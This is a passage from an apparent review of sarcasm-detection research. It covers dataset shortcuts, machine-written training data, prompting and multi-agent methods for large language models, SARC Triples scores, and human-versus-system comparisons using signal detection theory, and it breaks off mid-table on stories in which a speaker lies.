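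One transfer result from Haroon is more encouraging. After training on debate posts, XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, scored a macro-F1 of 0.788 on other debate posts and 0.642 on tweets from a 2018 irony detection competition. Most of this drop of nearly 15 points came from the tweets being harder, since the same model trained on the tweets themselves reached only 0.688. Training on the wrong kind of text accounted for less than five points. In Jang and Frassinelli's table, the equivalent loss on tweets is 14 points. One possible reason for the difference is that outside annotators labelled both of Haroon's datasets, whereas iSarcasmEval records what the tweets' writers intended. Haroon ran each experiment with one random starting point, so a gap of a few points could also be chance. Most of Haroon's other transfers failed. In three of the four between fake news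 datasets, accuracy was about 50%. For the transfer from tweets to debate posts, Haroon reports a collapse in one place and a technical error in another, so it is unclear what happened.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes a text sarcastic. Haroon compared XLM-RoBERTa with a logistic regression that used only counts of words and word pairs, weighted so that very common words matter less. The simple classifier scored 0.730 on the debate posts and 0.660 on the tweets, behind the large model by 5.8 and 2.8 points. Its features don't capture who says what to whom, yet it achieves most of the larger model's score. Post length may be another shortcut, since the sarcastic debate posts average 42 words and the sincere ones 56. These results don't prove that the large model relies on the same features, but its score of 0.788 on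 the debate posts is no evidence that it has learned much more than vocabulary.

Recorded comedy adds other shortcuts. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) points out that sitcoms usually have canned laughter and that a model can learn which characters tend to be sarcastic. Ordinary conversation would offer neither clue, so the researchers made a version of the television dataset without the shortcut labels. *PragMatch* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its test, which pairs pictures with captions. People wrote the sarcastic captions on social media, while a model wrote the literal ones, so a program could separate the two by style alone.

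A classifier can also use the publisher as a shortcut. In one of Haroon's fake news datasets, every true article came from Reuters and every false one came from websites that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had flagged. The word-count classifier scored a perfect 1.000, more plausibly by recognising Reuters' house style than by checking the news.

This matters for *Small Wins Big*, a study of mixed Hindi and English. Labelled sarcasm in the mixed language is scarce, so the researchers took English headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and *HuffPost*, an ordinary news site, and translated some of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every *Onion* headline counts as sarcastic and every *HuffPost* headline as sincere. They trained DistilBERT on 18,760 English headlines, then on 2,342 more that were either in English or in the mixed language. The test set had 2,344 mixed-language headlines,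 half from each publisher.

After training on the additional English headlines, DistilBERT reached 64.5% accuracy. After training on the mixed-language headlines, it reached 83.9%, correctly flagging 909 of the 1,172 *Onion* headlines as sarcastic and wrongly flagging 115 from *HuffPost*. The four prompted models did much worse.

| Prompted model | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with a few examples |
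|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 58.1% | 56.1% |
| Mistral | 53.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.5% | 62.3% |

With no examples, Phi 4 leaned strongly towards answering "sarcastic", which its score does not show. It called 1,963 of the 2,344 headlines sarcastic, including 860 of the 1,172 from *HuffPost*.

The study is good evidence that a small model with the right training examples can beat a larger one without them. *SarcasmBench* (2024) also found that fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones, and Song and colleagues report the same for Indonesian. The study is weaker evidence about sarcasm, because DistilBERT had seen thousands of examples of *The Onion*'s style, while the prompted models had to judge whether a headline was sarcastic without knowing that the label meant "from *The Onion*". Another *Onion* headline that DistilBERT missed was "Child on first day at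 refugee camp misses dead parents". It is satire, but a reader who didn't know the source could reasonably call it sincere. The prompted models were also small open models that ran on the researchers' own hardware, so the comparison does not extend to the strongest systems of late 2026.

The effect of extra training supports the suspicion that the classifier learned a style specific to English headlines. When the later training was in English, accuracy on the mixed-language test peaked at 0.71 with about 5,000 English headlines in the first stage, and fell to 0.63 as the researchers added the rest. Two bilingual checkers also found 15% of a sample of 350 translations unsatisfactory, and the researchers blame some of the errors on humour lost in translation.

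### Machine-written sarcasm

Researchers who lack labelled sarcasm data increasingly generate it with large language models. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models had near-perfect accuracy on machine-written data but did no better than random guessing on human speech. They attribute the difference to the models' use of shortcuts, and support this with three kinds of analysis.

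Entropy measures how unpredictable text is. If a writer's next word is one of four equally likely words, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a 90% probability and another has 10%, it is about 0.5 bits. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing has low entropy, and Mahato and colleagues argue that the models they tested learned to detect this pattern. That helps them identify sarcasm only if entropy differs between the sarcastic and sincere texts, which could happen if a machine wrote one class and people wrote the other, or if a machine wrote both but made the sarcasm more formulaic.

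The researchers also studied the geometry of hidden states, the vectors that a network computes between its input and its answer. This can show whether texts group together by meaning or by something else, such as who wrote them. Both this and the entropy analysis can only find features that correlate with the model's answers. The third analysis used causal interventions, in which researchers change one thing and see whether the answer changes too. This gives stronger evidence that a model uses a feature. From all three analyses, Mahato and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically blind" to the cues that make a remark ironic, and that high scores on machine-written tests come from recognising patterns in generated text.

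Their result is a strong reason to distrust a high score on a machine-written test. It doesn't show that models cannot learn to detect human sarcasm, since BERT scored 0.77 on debate posts that people wrote. The accuracy on human speech is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same material. People did little better than chance in Kruger and Epley's e-mail experiment, and a transcript, like an e-mail, loses the tone of voice.

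Machine-written sarcasm may be easier to spot than human sarcasm, which would produce much the same drop in accuracy. Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write sarcastic tweets modelled on those in iSarcasmEval. Twelve volunteers then labelled a mixture of real and machine-written tweets as ironic, sarcastic or neutral, without knowing which were which. They labelled 24 of the 70 real sarcastic tweets as neutral, but only 6 of the 70 machine-written ones. In a separate task, they recognised only 54% of the machine-written sarcastic tweets as artificial, so the tweets often passed as real even though their sarcasm was easier to spot. Training data like this would contain few examples of sarcasm that even careful readers miss.

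Machine-written examples can be useful alongside human-written ones. Majer and colleagues fine-tuned BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets, on the human-written examples and got an F1 of 0.70. Adding an equal number of machine-written tweets raised this to 0.754 with their best recipe for generating them, but only about half of the recipes beat 0.70. The human-only baseline varied by about 0.07 between runs, so the gain from any single recipe is uncertain. On average, performance stopped improving once machine-written tweets made up about half of the training set, and Majer and colleagues think this is because so many of them were easy to learn.

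## How prompted large language models do

Fine-tuned classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples what counts as sarcastic in one dataset. A prompted model usually has no such examples and relies on what it learned about sarcasm in earlier training.

### From a prompt to a verdict

*SarcasmBench* uses a typical prompt, which asks whether a text "expresses sarcasm" and tells the model to return only "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic". The model then computes a probability for each possible next word, as it does with any text. If "sarcastic" gets 0.6 and "non-sarcastic" gets 0.4, the model normally answers "sarcastic", and a program records that word as the label.

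A fine-tuned classifier learns from its examples roughly how common sarcasm is in a dataset. A prompted model relies on whatever leaning towards "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic" it picked up in training, which nobody has adjusted to suit the data. It cannot correct this leaning as it goes along, because researchers usually send each text separately, as *Small Wins Big* did with its sentences in mixed Hindi and English.

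The leaning can be extreme. *SarcasmBench* includes a test set of 299 tweets from iSarcasmEval, 38 of them sarcastic. The precision, recall and accuracy in the paper's tables imply that LLaMA 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, called 297 of the 299 sarcastic when its prompt contained no examples, and only 14 when it contained two labelled examples. Eleven of those 14 were sincere.

A prompted model also applies the everyday meaning of "sarcastic", which may not match the dataset's labels. One tweet in *SarcasmBench* describes being half Spanish and unable to speak Spanish as "honestly so disappointing". GPT-4 labelled it sincere, but the dataset labels it sarcastic. All three models in the comparison labelled another tweet, "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend", sarcastic, but the dataset labels it sincere. *SarcasmBench* counts both as model errors, but many readers would agree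 with the models' labels. A classifier can learn a dataset's odd labelling through fine-tuning, while a prompted model that hasn't learned it scores lower.

### Eleven large models on six datasets

*SarcasmBench* compared eleven large language models with smaller, fine-tuned pretrained models (eight according to its abstract, five in its tables) on debate posts and tweets from six datasets. Most of the large models were open models with six to eight billion parameters, and the rest were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku.

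The researchers tried three styles of prompt. The first contained only the instruction and the text. The second added examples, which a program chose from the labelled training set for their similarity to the text. The third, chain-of-thought prompting, added examples with worked reasoning and had the model reason in steps before answering. The second and third use labelled data, though far less directly than fine-tuning does.

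GPT-4 Turbo did much better than the other large models. With no examples in the prompt, it reached an F1 of 82.2% on tweets collected by hashtag, and Claude 3 Haiku came second with 71.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 over all six datasets was 64.5% with no examples and 68.4% with two. Six or eight examples worked less well than two.

*SarcasmBench* concludes that large models still trail fine-tuned ones such as RoBERTa, which averaged above 70%, but the two groups' averages are not comparable. The large models' F1 scores are for the sarcastic class, whereas the fine-tuned models' scores don't fit that definition and appear to be averages over both classes. The difference matters on IAC-V1, a set of debate posts in which 248 of the 417 test posts are sarcastic. A program that labels every post there as sarcastic gets an F1 of 75% for the sarcastic class, higher than the listed score of any fine-tuned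 model.

Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. By that measure, the best prompted model of early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with two examples, was roughly comparable with fine-tuned classifiers on two of three datasets and clearly worse on the third. It scored 73.3% on IAC-V1, against 70.1% for the best fine-tuned model, and 74.5% against 81.7% on IAC-V2, a larger set of debate posts. On the iSarcasmEval tweets it scored 79.3% against 79.5%, but labeling every tweet sincere would have scored 87%.

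Reasoning in steps lowered GPT-4's average F1 from 68.4% to 64.7%, and that of Mistral, a small open model, from 55.8% to 47.5%. On the iSarcasmEval tweets, GPT-4 with two examples and no reasoning caught 34 of the 38 sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 58 sincere ones. With reasoning, it caught 33 and wrongly flagged 97. One likely explanation for the extra false alarms is that each sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for its answer. A model looking for sarcasm in a tweet can nearly always find an exaggeration or an odd emphasis, and writing that down makes it more likely to answer "sarcastic".

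### Telling the model what to look for

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tried to improve the content of models' reasoning by having them look for cues, or signs of sarcasm in a text's wording, context or emotion. They organised the search in four ways.

Chain of contradiction is the simplest and has three steps. For "I love sitting in traffic", it would go like this:

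1. The first prompt asks for the surface sentiment, as shown by keywords, phrases or emojis. The model answers that it is positive, because of "love".
2. The second asks what the sentence really means, and tells the model to check rhetorical devices, style, punctuation and common sense. The model answers that traffic jams waste people's time, so the speaker is probably annoyed.
3. The third asks whether the two answers agree. They don't, so the model returns "Sarcastic".

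The other three methods use more cues. Graph of cues starts from one cue, such as the keywords, and has the model keep choosing the next most useful of ten cues until it is 95% confident. Bagging of cues gives the model several random subsets of the ten, gets a verdict from each and takes a majority vote. Tensor of cues has the model write down three kinds of cue, combines their vectors and trains a few added layers on labelled examples. This method needs access to the model's internals, so Yao and colleagues could test it only on the two small open models.

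These are the average macro-F1 scores, in per cent, on four datasets: the two sets of debate posts, tweets from a 2018 irony competition called SemEval, and the television scenes in MUStARD.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.8 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 55.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
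| Graph of cues | 67.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Bagging of cues | 66.8 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.9 |
| Tensor of cues | not tested | not tested | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Only chain of contradiction improved on the plain prompt for both large models, by 3.0 points for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Claude. Graph of cues and bagging of cues slightly lowered the large models' scores but raised Llama's a good deal. Tensor of cues produced the largest gains, but it is trained on labels, so those gains are better evidence for training than for prompting. The results also vary a lot between datasets. Graph of cues raised GPT-4o's score on the SemEval tweets from 63.2% to 74.0% but lowered it on the larger set of debate posts from 72.0% to 61.3%.

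These results are consistent with *SarcasmBench*, which shares two authors with this paper. General step-by-step reasoning failed in both papers, and lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points in this one. Chain of contradiction also reasons in steps, but each step answers a specific question drawn from a theory of sarcasm. *SarcasmBench* suggests that general reasoning fails partly because it does not use the contradiction between a remark's surface meaning and its intended meaning.

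Both papers also propose a second explanation, that people understand sarcasm all at once rather than in logical steps, so reasoning in steps is the wrong method. The success of chain of contradiction on the large models counts against this. Yao and colleagues concede that their comparison is inconclusive, though they think the results on the small models favour the idea.

Chain of contradiction can also go wrong on sincere remarks like the new parent's "I loved being up with her at 4 a.m." The second prompt tells the model to look for the true meaning, and a model that associates 4 a.m. with lost sleep will find a contradiction where there is none. Yao and colleagues report that all three prompting-only methods leaned towards false alarms.

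### Questions taken from theories of irony

*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) puts more of the theory into the prompt. The method uses two requests. The first has the model summarise the conversation, repeat the remark and answer six questions about it: what it implies, what it takes for granted, what the speaker hopes to achieve, whether the tone is positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal meaning differs from the implied one. The second has the model reflect on this analysis, correct it and decide whether the remark is sarcastic.

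The prompt's questions cover Grice's implicature and Clark and Gerrig's pretence. The paper includes the echoic theory as background, but the prompt has no question about whose hope or prediction the speaker might be repeating.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 86.7% on the SemEval tweets and from 67.2% to 79.4% on the television scenes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 75.1% to 81.5% on the tweets but fell from 74.8% to 72.6% on television. Lee and colleagues copied the plain-prompt scores from the earlier paper because Yao and colleagues had not yet published their code. Some of the difference may therefore come from a different version of the model or a different way of reading its answers.

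*The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on public discourse in Nigeria, reports that later researchers raised macro-F1 by up to 9.87% by adding retrieved background material to the method. It also describes a kind of sarcasm that the six questions do not cover, in which a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark a remark as sarcastic.

### Systems with several agents

Newer systems divide the work among agents, which are separate requests to a language model, each with its own instructions. Another program or request combines the agents' answers.

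*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system on GPT-4o. The system first retrieves the three sarcastic and three sincere training texts most similar to the remark and has the model explain each label. A planner then decides whether the remark looks like a violated expectation, a case that needs background knowledge, or simple irony. The planner chooses from six specialist agents, including one for exaggeration and rhetorical questions and one for people and events. It uses one to three agents for simple irony and more for the other two kinds. A final prompt asks the model to weigh the agents' reports and give a probability of sarcasm, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

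The system averaged 77.7% accuracy on the four datasets that Yao and colleagues used, compared with 68.7% for a plain GPT-4o prompt and 73.0% for the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. Without the retrieved examples, it still averaged 75.1%, so most of its gain over the plain prompt did not depend on labelled texts. On the television scenes, retrieval made no difference. The system takes about 19 seconds per text.

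Retrieving misleading examples can also cause errors at every later stage. One sincere tweet said "you'll get that" about people who refer to themselves in the plural, and mentioned another account. The system retrieved sarcastic tweets that looked similar because they also talked about Twitter accounts. The planner then described the tweet as indirect mockery, the specialists found weak signs of it, and the final request gave a 0.85 probability that the tweet was sarcastic. In 97% of its errors on the SemEval tweets, the system classified a sincere tweet as sarcastic.

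Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turned the idea of a violated expectation into arithmetic. One agent rates the literal meaning of a text from −1 to 1. Another imagines a situation in which somebody might write it, and a third rates how people would normally feel in that situation. A program then subtracts:

D = M − E

where M is the literal rating and E the expected one. For "I love sitting in traffic", M might be 0.9 and E might be −0.7, which makes D 1.6. The program also records whether the two ratings have opposite signs, as they do here. Another agent rates how well a sarcastic intention would fit the text and the situation. That rating can separate the traffic remark from the new parent's, for which D might be just as large.

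Logistic regression combines these numbers, using weights and a cut-off fitted to labelled examples. The intention rating mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy on every dataset, while removing the size of D had a smaller effect. This agrees with the theories of sarcasm, in which an obvious contradiction is sarcastic only if the speaker intends the listener to notice it.

The system averaged 75.0% accuracy on the debate posts and the SemEval tweets, compared with 73.1% for a single plain prompt to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini. IAC-V1 has only about 200 test posts in this study, so the system's gain from 72.5% to 74.5% on that dataset means it classified four more posts correctly.

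The two researchers also re-ran earlier methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Chain, graph and bagging of cues all scored below the plain prompt, as did CAF-I, an earlier multi-agent system by some of the researchers behind *RAM-SD*. CAF-I's average accuracy was 66.5%, against 77.4% on the same three datasets in the paper by Zhou and colleagues. The table compares the main methods with a plain prompt, by average accuracy in per cent. The rows cover different datasets, so scores are best compared within a row.

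| Method | Model | Plain prompt | With the method | Needs labelled examples | Source of the plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of contradiction (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 68.7 | 71.4 | No | Same study |
| Chain of contradiction (Inoshita and Mizuno) | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.1 | 71.8 | No | Same study |
| Metacognitive prompting (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.1 | No | Earlier paper |
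| Agents without retrieval (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 68.7 | 75.1 | No | Matches earlier paper |
| Agents with retrieval (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 68.7 | 77.7 | Yes | Matches earlier paper |
| World-model agents (Inoshita and Mizuno) | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.1 | 75.0 | Yes | Same study |

The plain-prompt scores in the paper by Zhou and colleagues are identical, to two decimal places, to those Yao and colleagues had published. Every gain of more than three points in the table is measured against scores from that earlier paper. When one team ran both the plain prompt and the new method, the change ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. The larger gains may still be real, since those methods are also more elaborate, but there is good reason to expect smaller gains from them on a newer model, at least until somebody runs both them and the plain prompt.

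### From Snarks to SARC Triples

General tests of language models have included sarcasm for several years. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which older models did poorly, includes Snarks, which shows two nearly identical sentences and asks which is sarcastic. By June 2024 Claude 3.5 had reached 93.1% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, and a test on which the best models all score above 90% is no longer useful for comparing them. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore replaced every task with a harder one in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, where SARC Triples took the place of Snarks.

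A SARC Triples question contains three Reddit posts, each with a reply. The model labels each reply 1 for sarcastic or 0 for not (for example, "1,0,0") and gets credit only if all three labels are right. The correct labels come from SARC's "/s" tags. The task has 200 questions, with 600 replies grouped at random.

Demanding three correct answers lowers the score a great deal. If a model labels each reply correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its score on the task is

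score = p³

A model that is right about 80% of replies scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and one that guesses scores 12.5%. The cube root of a score gives an estimate of accuracy per reply.

| Model | Score on SARC Triples | Implied accuracy per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.5% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 28.5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 65% |
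| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.0% | 62% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning model) | 24.0% | 62% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B (reasoning model) | 22.0% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.0% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.5% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0% | 52% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |

Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the replies were grouped at random, so hard ones do not cluster in the same questions. It could still fail if a model's answer to one reply affects its next answer, for instance because the model tends to output a mixture of 0s and 1s. GPT-4o's implied accuracy is close to the 70% that Gole and Miranskyy measured for a 2023 version of GPT-4 on Reddit comments about politics, which suggests that the estimates are about right.

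Much of the difficulty of SARC Triples comes from its scoring, which requires a model to get all three replies in a question right. A score of 38.5% is consistent with getting nearly three in four replies right. The scoring also magnifies any fault in the labels. If missing context and missing tags limited even an excellent reader to 85% per reply, that reader could expect to score only about 61%. With only 200 questions, each score also has a margin of error of up to seven points either way, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash is better.

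Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did badly on sarcasm. The best of them, o3-mini, averaged 54.2% over all 23 tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, against 22.3% for GPT-4o, but it scored 14.5 points below GPT-4o on SARC Triples, its worst result relative to GPT-4o on any task. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* concludes that reasoning models gain most on formal problems such as counting and arithmetic, and little on humour, common sense and sarcasm.

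This fits the failure of step-by-step prompting, but model size may also explain part of it. As its name suggests, o3-mini is small, and size seems to matter on this task, since Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the smaller Flash-Lite by 10.5 points. But DeepSeek R1 is large, and it also scored well below GPT-4o.

### Newer models and a harder question

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) sorted the sarcastic remarks in MUStARD's television scenes into seven kinds: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic. They asked models released in 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to name the kind of sarcasm in a remark or answer that it was not sarcastic.

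Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for all five models, from 34.2% to 50.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 46.8% to 53.0% for Gemini 2.5. These scores are low, because about half of the scenes are not sarcastic and a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would get about half right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised accuracy from 51.2% to 57.1% but lowered macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, from 0.30 to 0.25. With reasoning, Claude recognised 91% of the sincere remarks but only 6% of the brooding ones, such as an employee's "Sure, I'd love to stay late again". The accuracy gain therefore probably came from the most common categories.

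Another prompt asked the model to name the emotions of the scene and the remark, then look for a mismatch between them. With Gemini 2.5, it gave the best macro-F1 in the study, 0.37. But with Claude, it cut the share of sincere remarks recognised as sincere from 91% to 66%. As with chain of contradiction, telling the model to look for a mismatch makes it more likely to report one.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and there appear to be no published scores for them on SARC Triples or the older sarcasm datasets. An overall average on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* would be a poor substitute, since o3-mini had the best average but one of the weaker results on sarcasm. The newest models are probably better at sarcasm than GPT-4o, because larger and more capable general models have usually done better on these tests. How much better is unknown, and the results for o3-mini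 and DeepSeek R1 are a reason not to estimate it from progress in mathematics or programming.

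## People and models judged on the same texts

An F1 of 0.6 can be poor or close to the best anyone could do, depending on how well people judge the same texts. Gole and Miranskyy's best fine-tuned model matched the average accuracy of five people on Reddit comments, but that average reflects how well a typical reader does alone. A majority vote of the five might have been more accurate than the model.

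### Five readers against the best systems of 2022

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of human score. They used the test sets from the iSarcasmEval competition, whose labels record what the writers meant. The English and Arabic sets each contain 1,400 texts, of which 200 are sarcastic. Five native speakers, recruited online, judged each text after passing a short test on clear examples. The researchers compared them with the winning system in each language. The English winner combined fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The Arabic winner combined several models based on MARBERT, a model pretrained on a billion tweets.

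People and systems also did a second task with 200 pairs of texts in each language. Each pair contained a sarcastic text and the same author's sincere version of it, and the judge had to pick the sarcastic one. In one English pair, the sarcastic text is "Another gorgeous day in sunny Accrington!" and the sincere one is a plain complaint about the town's wet and windy weather.

| Judge | English texts, F1 | English pairs, accuracy | Arabic texts, F1 | Arabic pairs, accuracy |
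|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five people | 0.613 | 0.970 | 0.665 | 0.935 |
| Individual people | 0.523 | 0.819 | 0.525 | 0.909 |
| Best system | 0.605 | 0.870 | 0.563 | 0.930 |

The majority vote beat the best system in every column, though by less than a point on the English texts and the Arabic pairs. The best system beat individual people in every column, but they would still have come second in each competition.

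Voting helps because people make different mistakes. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Abu Farha and colleagues tried voting with the five best systems and always got a lower score than the best system alone. They conclude that readers know different things, while the systems tend to fail on the same texts. The score may also have dropped because the other four systems were weaker than the winner.

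The reported score of 0.819 for individuals on the English pairs looks too low. The majority was right on 97% of the pairs, and on average 94% of the votes went to the majority's answer, so at least 91% of all votes must have been correct. That is also above the system's 0.870. The reported score may be an average over annotators that gives someone who judged a handful of pairs the same weight as someone who judged a hundred, but the researchers do not explain how they calculated it. On the 1,400 single texts, the system did better than individuals. It was right on 88% of the texts, while at most about 83% of the individual votes can have been correct.

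### Telling sarcasm apart and being ready to call it

The researchers also give the number of texts that each side got right and wrong. These counts are enough to rebuild the full results for the majority vote and the best system.

| | English, people | English, system | Arabic, people | Arabic, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts caught (of 200) | 161 | 128 | 150 | 176 |
| Sincere texts wrongly flagged (of 1,200) | 164 | 95 | 101 | 249 |
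| F1 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.563 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 80.5% |

On the English texts, people had a higher F1 than the system but lower accuracy. Abu Farha and colleagues' own figure shows that the system correctly identified more of the sincere texts than people did (1,105 versus 1,036), although they write that humans did better on both types of text. The system's lead in accuracy is unlikely to be luck. It was right on 125 texts that people got wrong and wrong on 89 that people got right, a difference that two equally accurate judges would produce less than 2% of the time. Neither accuracy is impressive, though, since a program that never flagged anything would score 85.7%, slightly more than the people did.

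People flagged 325 English texts as sarcastic and the system flagged 223, so some of the difference between them is in how readily each labels a text sarcastic. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people make uncertain decisions, separates this readiness from the ability to recognise sarcasm, which F1 and accuracy do not.

The theory assumes that each text leaves the judge with an impression of how sarcastic it is, which can be strong or weak. Sarcastic texts leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each follows a bell curve. The judge says "sarcastic" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Two numbers describe such a judge. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between them.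 Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of sarcastic texts that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate F, the share of sincere texts that the judge flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. A judge with a c of 0 favors neither answer, one with a negative c says "sarcastic" readily, and one with a positive c is reluctant to say it.

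People called 161 of the 200 sarcastic English texts sarcastic (H = 0.805), along with 164 of the 1,200 sincere ones (F = 0.137). The z values are 0.86 and −1.10, so d′ is 1.96 and c is 0.12. For the system, H is 0.64 and F is 0.079, with z values of 0.36 and −1.41, so d′ is 1.77 and c is 0.53. People were slightly better at telling sarcastic texts from sincere ones, and the system was much more reluctant to call a text sarcastic. The difference in d′ is only about 0.2, and each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so 1,400 texts are too few to be confident that people really were better.

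On the Arabic texts, d′ was practically the same for people (2.05) and the system (1.99), even though people led by ten points of F1 and nearly nine points of accuracy. The criterion was 0.35 for people and −0.18 for the system, so the system flagged far too many texts for a set in which only one in seven was sarcastic. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a system with the same d′ and the people's cut-off would have caught about 148 sarcastic texts and wrongly flagged about 107 sincere ones. Its F1 would have been about 0.65, close to the people's 0.665.

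The pairs also avoid the problem, because one of the two texts is always sarcastic and a tendency to answer "sarcastic" can't help or hurt. On the English pairs, the five voters beat the system by ten points, which is the best evidence in this study that people had an advantage in 2022. On the Arabic pairs, they led by one pair out of 200.

The same calculation gives GPT-4 Turbo a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of −0.24 on the iSarcasmEval tweets in *SarcasmBench*, with two examples in the prompt. Its sensitivity was therefore close to that of five people voting. When the model reasoned in steps, d′ fell to about 1.4, so reasoning made it worse at telling sarcastic tweets from non-sarcastic ones, as well as readier to say "sarcastic". With only 38 sarcastic tweets, the figure of 2.0 could easily be off by half a point, and the people judged a different and larger set of texts.

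### Which texts each side got wrong

Abu Farha and colleagues sorted the sarcastic texts by theme and counted the misses to see what made texts hard. These are the English results.

| What the sarcasm involves | Texts | Missed by people | Missed by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the speaker | 50 | 14 | 29 |
| A clash between the words and an emoji or other sign of emotion | 45 | 5 | 8 |
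| A clash between the words and the implied feeling | 42 | 1 | 6 |
| World knowledge | 31 | 13 | 15 |
| A phrase that means something other than its separate words suggest | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| An idiom | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Praise of the government | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| A typing error | 4 | 1 | 2 |

People had most trouble with sarcasm that needs world knowledge, missing 42% of it, while the system had most trouble with sarcasm that depends on who is speaking, missing 58%. Both did well when the text itself contains a clash, as in "I love failing exams". People and the system missed the same 30 of the 200 sarcastic texts. One was "Thoughts and prayers will actually work this time", where recognizing the sarcasm depends on knowing how Americans use that phrase after shootings. Another praised Joe Biden as a president unlike any other, which someone could say sincerely.

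The table counts only misses, so it doesn't establish that people understand every kind of sarcasm better. People flagged more texts of all kinds as sarcastic, so they would miss fewer sarcastic ones in every row even if they understood no better. In Arabic, the system flagged more texts than people did, and it missed no more sarcastic ones than they did on any theme and far fewer on some. It missed none of 45 proverbs, while people missed 10, and it missed 1 of 21 texts with dialect words, while people missed 8.

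The Arabic numbers also don't fit the researchers' conclusion that trained models often struggle with idioms and proverbs. The system missed 7 of 58 Arabic idioms and people missed 13. The system probably has a real advantage in dialects, because the researchers matched annotators to texts at random. An Egyptian reader may never have seen a Palestinian expression that probably appears in the billion tweets used to train a model. World knowledge accounted for 83% of the Arabic system's misses. Human readers understood a joke that a Jordanian driver loses 79% of his good deeds on the kingdom's streets, but the system missed it.

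Errors on texts labeled sincere show a weakness in the labels. Both people and models marked as sarcastic a tweet about losing a follower after mentioning an illness, which ends "Dontcha love Twitter." Its author had labeled it sincere, but the researchers suspect the author was wrong. People also marked "good for her" as sarcastic, though those three words alone can't show whether it was. No judge can be expected to score perfectly against labels like these, so the gap between people's score of 0.613 and 1 is a poor measure of how much better a judge could do.

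### Stories in which the speaker lies

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, built a set of stories that tests whether a person or model can tell sarcasm from a lie. Datasets of posts and tweets don't test this.

The researchers wrote 14 versions of each of ten short stories from a psychology experiment, 140 in all. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing together in an opera, and Amy says afterwards, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The versions change the story around the remark but not the remark itself, except for one that puts quotation marks round a word.

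| What changes | Versions | In the opera story |
|---|---|---|
| How badly things went | 5 | From long applause to laughter, boos and people walking out |
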